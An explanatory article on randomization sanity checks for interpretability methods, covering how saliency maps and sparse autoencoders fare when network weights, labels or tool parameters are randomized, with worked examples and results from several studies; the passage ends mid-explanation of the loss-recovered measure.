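# Randomization sanity checks for sparse autoencoders and other mechanistic interpretability methods

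## What do sparse autoencoders claim to find, and what is a randomization check?

A randomization sanity check tests an interpretability method, which is a method for explaining what goes on inside a neural network. A researcher runs the method on a trained network, and again on something that lacks the structure the method is meant to reveal, such as a copy of the network whose learned weights have been replaced with random numbers. If the two results are similar, the result from the trained network is poor evidence that the method found anything the network learned. In 2018, such tests cast doubt on several kinds of saliency map, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. Researchers have since applied the same tests to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a network's computations from its internal parts, and especially to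 one of its most popular tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using parameters called weights, which are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. The values it computes for each input are called activations. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding.

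A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, plain blocks of neurons) transform the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector it reads, so the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and note that information added to it persists unless a later layer deletes it. A final step converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. When SAE researchers speak of an activation, they usually mean the whole vector at one layer and one position. In Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B, that vector has 2,304 numbers.

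Reading such a vector one number at a time works badly for many networks, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in a well-known vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Reading single coordinates is even less promising in the residual stream, because nothing singles them out. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, without changing the network's behaviour.

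### The superposition hypothesis

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons. A feature, in this literature, is a property of the input that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength. In symbols,

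$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is an activation with $n$ dimensions, the $f_j$ are feature directions, and the coefficients $a_j$ are mostly zero. The superposition hypothesis is that $m$ is larger than $n$, perhaps much larger.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions need only be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $n$. Directions that overlap slightly cause interference, meaning that the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of another. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out faint signals.

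Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained on synthetic data. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important features when they were dense. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, though most work on SAEs starts from it.

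### What an autoencoder does

If activations really are sparse sums of hidden directions, one might hope to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE is a small separate network that attempts this. It approximates each activation as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

(plus a constant offset). The SAE learns the directions $d_j$, which together form its dictionary. Each $z_j$ is the amount of direction $d_j$ used for this particular $x$. A value $z_j$ and its direction $d_j$ together are called a latent. Latents are parts of the SAE, and they may or may not match anything the network represents. Researchers often call them "features" too, but that name implies a match that still has to be shown.

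Two pieces do the work. The encoder computes the latent values from the activation,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each value by its direction and adds up the results. Dictionaries are large: an SAE with 32 latents for every dimension of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 73,728 of them. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together, over many millions of activations, to minimize

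$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total latent activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without some constraint of this kind, the problem would have no useful answer, because a vector can be written as a mixture of directions in endless ways when the directions far outnumber its entries.

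The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks all latent values towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with the TopK encoder. It keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each activation and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

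Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset, which the decoder adds back. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents (written L0) directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. L0 is typically between a few dozen and a few hundred. Variants such as BatchTopK and JumpReLU have the same basic aim but enforce sparsity differently. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

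In a made-up example with two dimensions and three latents, let the directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, set all offsets to zero, and let each row of the encoder equal the matching direction. For the activation $x = (1.3, 1.5)$, the encoder computes 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. With $k = 1$, TopK keeps only the 1.98, and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584). The squared error is 0.112² + 0.084² = 0.0196. Reconstructing $x$ exactly, as $1.3\,d_1 + 1.5\,d_2$, takes two latents. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, the one-latent version has a loss of 0.0196 + 0.198, or about 0.22, and the exact version has a loss of 0.28, so the L1 loss also favours the sparser description.

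This calculation doesn't depend on whether the network uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) for anything. The same is true of full-scale SAEs. The ambitious claim for SAEs is that the learned $d_j$ line up with the network's own $f_j$, but the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues noted early on that an SAE trained on activations could in theory capture structure in the text alone, with no relevance to what the network does. They therefore also checked what happened to the network's output when they altered individual latents.

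### How researchers score an SAE

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers judge sparse autoencoders by indirect scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collected many of these scores into a single suite, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls the de facto standard. Four kinds of score matter most for the randomization checks.

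**Explained variance** measures reconstruction. It compares the SAE's average squared error with the error of a lazy guess that returns the mean activation every time:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than the mean. Suppose the toy SAE above also meets the activation (0.7, 0.1). TopK keeps $d_1$ with value 0.7, for a squared error of 0.01. The average squared error over the two activations is 0.0148. Their mean is (1.0, 0.8), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.58 from it, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.0148/0.58, or about 0.97. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Replacing the activation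 with zeros instead gives a score of 0. Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction can score well. They also point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every possible activation by keeping a separate direction for each, yet explain nothing.

**Auto-interpretability** measures whether a short description can capture when a latent is active. The approach comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They run a large body of text through the network and the SAE and record where each latent is active. For each latent, a language model (the explainer)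 receives 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked and writes a description, such as "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement". A language model acting as scorer then uses the description, without seeing those excerpts, to make predictions about other pieces of text.

OpenAI's original scorer had to predict how strongly the neuron fired on every token, which takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues proposed yes-or-no tasks that take less. In detection scoring, the scorer predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. A description can score well on one task and badly on the other. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the" in legal contracts, and the description mentions only the word "the". The scorer can do well at fuzzing by accepting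 excerpts in which "the" is marked, but it will do badly at detection because almost every excerpt contains the word.

Researchers often summarize these judgements as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives get ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives get 0.6 and 0.1, the positive is rated higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Other groups report accuracy on a test set that is half positive and half negative. Guessing also gives 0.5 there, but the two measures are not interchangeable. Both measure how well an explanation matches a latent's activity. They don't cover the mechanism that produces the activity or its downstream effects, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged in its own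 explanations.

**Sparse probing** instead starts with a concept that people chose in advance and looks for latents that track it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values. For a concept such as positive sentiment, Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average value on positive and negative examples, pick the $k$ latents with the largest difference, and train a linear probe on only those. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that a single latent tracks the concept fairly well. The original SAEBench version uses five datasets, and a newer version uses 113. In an audit of the suite, Chanin found the newer version the most reliable of the scores, though even it has trouble distinguishing close variants of one SAE design.

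**Causal editing** asks whether changing latents changes the network's output in the intended way. The usual test is RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built from entities with several known attributes: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Take Paris and Tokyo. The SAE encodes the activations for both names. A training step then selects a set of latents whose values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, the decoder turns the altered latents back into an activation, and the network carries on from there. If the aim was to edit the country alone, the network should now place Paris in Japan and still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, the Isolation score is the share in which other attributes stay put, and the overall score is their average:

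$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

The formula gives a RAVEL score of about 0.5 to an edit that has no effect, because the edit gets zero for Cause and full marks for Isolation. An edit that swaps every attribute also scores about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only about 0.1 better than either.

Researchers still use these measures routinely. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, reports results on RAVEL and on sparse probing over 113 tasks.

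### The logic of a randomization check

All of these scores can be high for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Text itself has structure, and a large dictionary gives a researcher many latents to choose from. A score on a trained network can't separate these explanations unless it is compared with a score obtained when the learned structure is absent. If a method gives much the same output in both cases, its output is not evidence of that structure. The structure may still be there, but showing this requires other evidence.

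In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The immediate fault was that it did not correct for making thousands of comparisons at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. The system used for comparison is called a null model. Null models are easy to make for neural networks, since anyone with a copy of the weights can overwrite them.

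What to randomize depends on the claim under test, and there are three candidates.

The component most commonly randomized is **the network's weights**. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this the model parameter randomization test and compare explanations from a trained network with explanations from an untrained one of the same architecture. For SAEs, the test also involves training a new SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replace a transformer's weights with random numbers, feed it ordinary text, train an SAE on the resulting activations, and score that SAE in the usual way. Only the network is untrained, so comparing this score with the score of an SAE from the trained network shows whether the score depends on the network's training.

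A researcher can instead randomize **the data or the labels**. Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of a training set, so that a picture of a bird is as likely to be labeled "truck" as anything else, and train a network on the result. A large enough network will memorize the shuffled labels, so its weights are trained even though the pictures have no real relation to their labels. Their example is CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same after the shuffle, it did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Heap and colleagues randomize the inputs. As a control, they keep a trained transformer but replace each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token occurs, so that a token no longer has a consistent vector.

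The remaining candidate for randomization is **the interpretability tool's own parameters**, while the network keeps its trained weights and reads ordinary text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fix either the SAE's decoder directions or its encoder weights at random values and train the rest. This kind of frozen baseline tests whether a score depends on the SAE having learned its dictionary, or its rule for switching latents on. It cannot show whether the score depends on the network's training, because everything the network learned is still present in the activations. An SAE could therefore pass one of these tests and fail another. Its scores might fall sharply on a random network, which would tie them to something the network learned, yet barely change when its decoder directions are random. The scores would then give no reason to think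 that the particular directions the SAE learned are the network's features.

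## What did randomization tests show about saliency maps?

Researchers borrowed these tests from work on image classifiers, which are networks that score a picture for each class on a fixed list. A saliency map assigns every pixel a number for how much it mattered to one of those scores, so a map for a photo of a bird might highlight the beak and the eye. By 2018 there were many ways to compute such maps. Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers had no agreed way to tell which were right and often judged them by visual appeal.

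### How the maps are made

The simplest method uses the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the score for a class, the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny model to show why such a map should depend on the weights. Take

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The gradient of a linear model with two inputs is $(w_1, w_2)$. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the saliency map is (2, 0.5), and the first input counts for four times as much as the second. If random values of −0.3 and 1.1 replace those weights, the map becomes (−0.3, 1.1). Everything the model learned is in its weights, so a map that explains what the model learned has to change when the weights change.

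Another popular method multiplies the gradient by the input. For the input (0, 4), this gives (0, 2) with the original weights and (0, 4.4) with the random ones. Because the first input is zero, both maps are blank there and highlight only the second input, so they would look the same to someone looking for bright spots, even though the values differ.

Other methods are more elaborate. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across an image) to produce a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute a gradient, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Its maps look crisp and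 appealing, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it cannot identify evidence against a class.

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues tested these methods on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also used a small convolutional network and an MLP, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

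Their main test was cascading randomization. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values, recomputed the map, then did the same to the next layer down, and continued until all the learned weights were gone. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while keeping the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers a map depends on. Drawing the random weights from a different distribution gave the same results.

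At each step they compared the new map with the original map of the same picture, using several measures of similarity:

- **Rank correlation** orders the pixels by importance in each map and measures how well the two orders agree, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The researchers calculated it both with the signs of the values and with absolute values.
- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares the average, spread and pattern of values patch by patch.
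- **Correlation of gradient histograms** (HOG) compares the directions in which brightness changes across each region, so it is sensitive to outlines.

When real maps were compared with random noise to calibrate the measures, every measure averaged close to zero over 50 pictures. A high value therefore means that two maps are alike.

For the shuffled-label test, the researchers trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

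| Method | After randomizing weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes, becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input | Outline of the object remains, signs scramble | Outline remains, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs scramble | Outline remains, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes while only higher layers are random | Still highlights most of the digit |

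The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The researchers applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays. For one X-ray, the trained network and a completely random network produced virtually indistinguishable maps.

In their original paper, Adebayo and colleagues wrongly called guided backpropagation completely invariant to randomization. In a correction published with their code, they explain that it is invariant only to randomizing the higher layers, and that randomizing the lower layers distorts the map. They kept their overall conclusions because the map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the input picture.

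Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input pass depends on the similarity measure. The bird remained visible after many layers had lost their learned weights, and rank correlation on absolute values, SSIM and HOG all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The sign indicates whether a pixel counts for or against the class, so the maps lost real information, though a person looking at them would easily miss the change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 retrospective, counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

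### Why an uninformative map can look right

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, so its output cannot explain what a classifier has learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. The edges in a photo of a bird outline the bird, which is also what a viewer expects a good classifier to rely on, so the viewer may take an edge-like map as confirmation that it does.

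A simple network shows how edges can appear in a gradient map. Suppose it slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, nine filter positions overlap each pixel, and the gradient at that pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same from pixel to pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern is different, so the edge stands out. The filter doesn't have to be trained for this to happen, so the network's structure is enough to turn a gradient map into a rough edge detector.

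When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input's structure can dominate the product. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by keeping a picture fixed and replacing the gradient with random numbers. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, whose background pixels are zero and stay zero in the product whatever the gradient is.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use saliency maps as a case study in how researchers can mislead themselves. They argue that the methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true. They also cite user studies in which the maps did little or nothing to help people predict what a network would do. They attribute the underlying problem to too few falsifiable hypotheses and too few baselines.

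They illustrate this with individual neurons. "If feature selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is a weak hypothesis because it doesn't specify how many selective neurons would occur by chance, or whether they could exist without being important. A stronger version predicts that disabling neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, with a larger reduction for more selective neurons. An SAE study that reports interpretable latents without a baseline has the same weakness as the first hypothesis.

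### Problems with the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticize these tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the outcome depends on the task the network was trained on. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network preserves a reasonable representation of the image, its map may well highlight the digit, which is also what a correct map for the trained network would highlight. The two maps then match even if the saliency method works correctly. ImageNet photos have a milder version of this problem, since many show one centred object.

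In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it influences both the trained network and the pictures used for testing. Yona and Greenfeld correct for this by averaging over tasks $t$ that could have produced the picture $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $E(x; M)$ is the saliency map for network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test amounts to using only the natural task.

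They then built tasks in which the correct map should look different from the map of a random network:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.
- They added rectangles or circles to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to recognize.
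- They placed two small ImageNet photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso's class. It reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps focused on the espresso, while maps from a random network covered both photos.

Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in every case. An edge detector would have marked both photos in each pair, so guided backpropagation must do more than find edges. The evidence is mainly example maps, which the 2018 study warned about, but here the researchers knew in advance what the maps should highlight. On ordinary photos, a viewer may still be unable to tell guided backpropagation's map for a trained network from its map for a random one. But the result shows that failing on such photos doesn't prove a method ignores the network.

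In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They blurred the regions that each map rated most important and measured how far the classifier's score fell. On three large networks, guided backpropagation did substantially better by this measure than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but it did worse than those three methods under cascading randomization. Blurring is an imperfect test because it produces unnatural pictures, but a complete reversal still needs an explanation.

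Part of the explanation is noise. One factor in the formula for SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of matching patches in the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A useless method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score, because the test rewards low similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an unearned advantage.

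Randomizing from the output downwards also leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond more strongly to some parts of the picture than to others, and the random layers above them tend to preserve this difference. Suppose the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, and the next layer's weights are normally distributed around zero. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the strong group's total contribution to a neuron is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most about 3%. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting many of the same places.

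Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomized the weights of one layer in ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, and found that the class scores before and after randomization were still strongly correlated. The part of the explanation that passed through the skip connection barely changed. This matters beyond image classifiers because a transformer's residual stream is built from the same kind of connection.

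Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation, but cannot rank the methods that pass. They do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is consistent with a yes-or-no use of the test. In its visual comparisons, all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomization.

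### Repairs and present use

Some of the same researchers later tried to repair the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, which is meant to remove the advantage of noisy methods. It also randomizes the network from the input upwards. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

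The efficient version drops the similarity measure. It compares the entropy of a map's values, written $\xi$, before and after complete randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map from the random network. The idea is that an explanation of a random network should be more disordered. On this score guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. The new score is not a dependable ranking either, since maps of pure random values did not always finish last. Every real method changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test.

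The result of a randomization test can depend more on the network being explained than on the method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three networks that locate objects in photos. They scored visible changes in the maps for 15 detections, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation would remove negative values, so the method behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard artifact kept the maps similar after randomization.

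Researchers now mostly use the tests as a minimum requirement. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper had already described them as useful initial checks, not an ultimate measure of quality. Researchers soon began to advertise that their methods passed, as in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents cascading randomization as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduces a new attribution method, runs the test as a routine check, and reports that the correlation with the original map falls as more layers are randomized.

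### Comparing maps and comparing populations

In a saliency test, the maps from the trained and randomized networks describe the same picture, so matching pixels refer to the same spot. A researcher can therefore correlate the two maps directly to measure how much a particular explanation depends on the weights. Most tests of SAEs don't allow such a direct comparison.

An SAE trained on a random transformer has no such correspondence with one trained on the real transformer. The two SAEs learn their dictionaries separately from different activations, so the 500th latent of one has no particular relation to the 500th latent of the other. Researchers therefore usually compare the average scores of the two sets of latents.

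Two sets of latents can have the same average auto-interpretability score even if they respond to very different things. Suppose the latents from a trained network respond to legal disputes, sarcasm and broken code, while those from a random network each respond to a single word. If a language model can describe both kinds equally well, both sets might have an average AUROC of 0.85. Detecting the difference would require measuring what the latents respond to.

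## Do sparse autoencoders find interpretable features in a transformer that was never trained?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do find interpretable features in random transformers by the usual automated score, which measures how well a language model can describe their latents. They score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. However, latents from random transformers mostly respond to particular words or word fragments, while some latents from trained transformers respond to a theme across many different words.

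### Anthropic's shuffled transformer

The first control of this kind appeared in a 2023 Anthropic paper that did much to popularize SAEs. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They then shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained another SAE on the shuffled network. Both networks contain the same weight values, so any difference between them must come from how training arranged those values.

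Many latents from the shuffled network responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognizable kind of text, such as computer code, and the researchers found no descriptions of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

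They also scored both sets of latents in three ways, and the scores disagreed:

- **Predicting activations.** Anthropic's language model Claude 2 wrote a description of each latent from 49 examples, then used the description to predict how active the latent would be in 60 others. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual values. The shuffled network's latents had the *higher* median.
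- **Human ratings.** On a 14-point scale, the trained network's latents did better. Up to three of those points depended on whether a latent's effect on the output fitted its description, and the shuffled network's latents got zero for that.
- **Predicting effects on the output.** Claude received the description and 100 tokens, half of them tokens that the latent makes more likely and half chosen at random, and judged which would plausibly come next. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one.

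The last result is unsurprising, because shuffling destroys any relation between what activates a latent and its effect through the later weights. It is still good evidence about the trained network. The SAE learns only from the MLP's activations, not from the later weights, so if a latent that responds to Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely, that agreement must come from the network.

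The overall median in the first result mixed two very different groups of latents. Bricken and colleagues called a latent "single-token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they were purer, responding to the same token even when only weakly active. They scored very well because a description such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and apply. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the shuffled network scored about as well as polysemantic neurons.

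These results were in an appendix and came from a tiny network. It was still possible that the problem would disappear in a larger model, where training can produce something complicated across more layers.

### Five versions of each network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training began. The models they tested had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each one they compared five conditions:

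- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Re-randomized, including embeddings:** random numbers replace every weight matrix. They come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix, so the overall scale of the weights is preserved.
- **Re-randomized, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings and the trained matrix that turns the final vector into predictions.
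- **Step 0:** the published weights from before training.
- **Noise control:** the trained weights, but with the token embeddings replaced by fresh random noise every time a token occurs. The researchers expected auto-interpretability to do no better than chance here.

The two kinds of random network are different controls. The step-0 weights are the ones the model started from, but training changes both the size and the arrangement of the weights. Re-randomizing the trained weights keeps their size but destroys their arrangement. The re-randomized networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 networks did, especially in the total activity of the latents in larger models.

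For each condition, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE had 64 latents per residual-stream dimension, with a total of 32 latents active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each latent and then did the fuzzing task.

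One hundred latents is a small sample. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so each of its SAEs has 262,144 latents. The sample is enough to estimate an average, but it could easily miss a rare and interesting kind of latent.

### The scores barely differ

The auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random networks were far closer to each other than to the noise control. This was true at every model size, for detection scoring as well as fuzzing. Heap and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of values, but for Pythia-6.9B they also list the scores of 16 randomly chosen latents per condition, two from each of eight layers. Their average fuzzing AUROCs are:

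| Condition | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 | All 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

With so few latents, each overall average is uncertain by about 0.03, so the first four rows are indistinguishable in the last column. The split by depth suggests a difference in the later layers, where the trained network's latents score worse than the random networks' latents. The curves for the full samples of 100 also show the trained network's scores declining in later layers. If latents in these layers represent more complicated things, they may score lower because they are harder to sum up in a sentence.

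The noise control has trained weights but scores at chance, while the step-0 network has no trained weights and scores 0.84. In this experiment, the score depended mainly on whether the same token always entered the network as the same vector, and little on whether the network had learned anything.

Scores rose with model size for both trained and random networks, but not for the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because larger models get larger SAEs, in which each latent covers less of the text and is therefore more specialized and easier to describe.

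The reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern. Explained variance and cosine similarity, which measures how closely the reconstruction's direction matches that of the original activation (1 is a perfect match), were both often far lower for the noise control than for the other conditions. The control's reconstruction errors also tended to grow from layer to layer, while those of the other conditions shrank. Independent random noise has no sparse structure, so an SAE with only 32 active latents is unlikely to reconstruct it well. The activations of a random transformer given real text were evidently much easier to reconstruct. Heap and colleagues suggest, based partly on toy models, that text already has sparse structure, which random networks preserve or even strengthen.

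The results were qualitatively similar when the researchers trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million for two of the models, and when they changed the dictionary size and the number of active latents for Pythia-160M. In one check on Pythia-1B, they trained SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These SAEs explained clearly less variance than the full-sized ones, but their auto-interpretability scores were close. The score was therefore insensitive to this drop in SAE quality, as well as to whether the network was trained or random.

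### Why loss recovered doesn't help

One common measure, loss recovered, doesn't work for this comparison at all. Its formula shows why:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0 for a trained network, the score is 7.6/8.0 = 0.95, so the reconstruction preserves most of what the network needs for its predictions.

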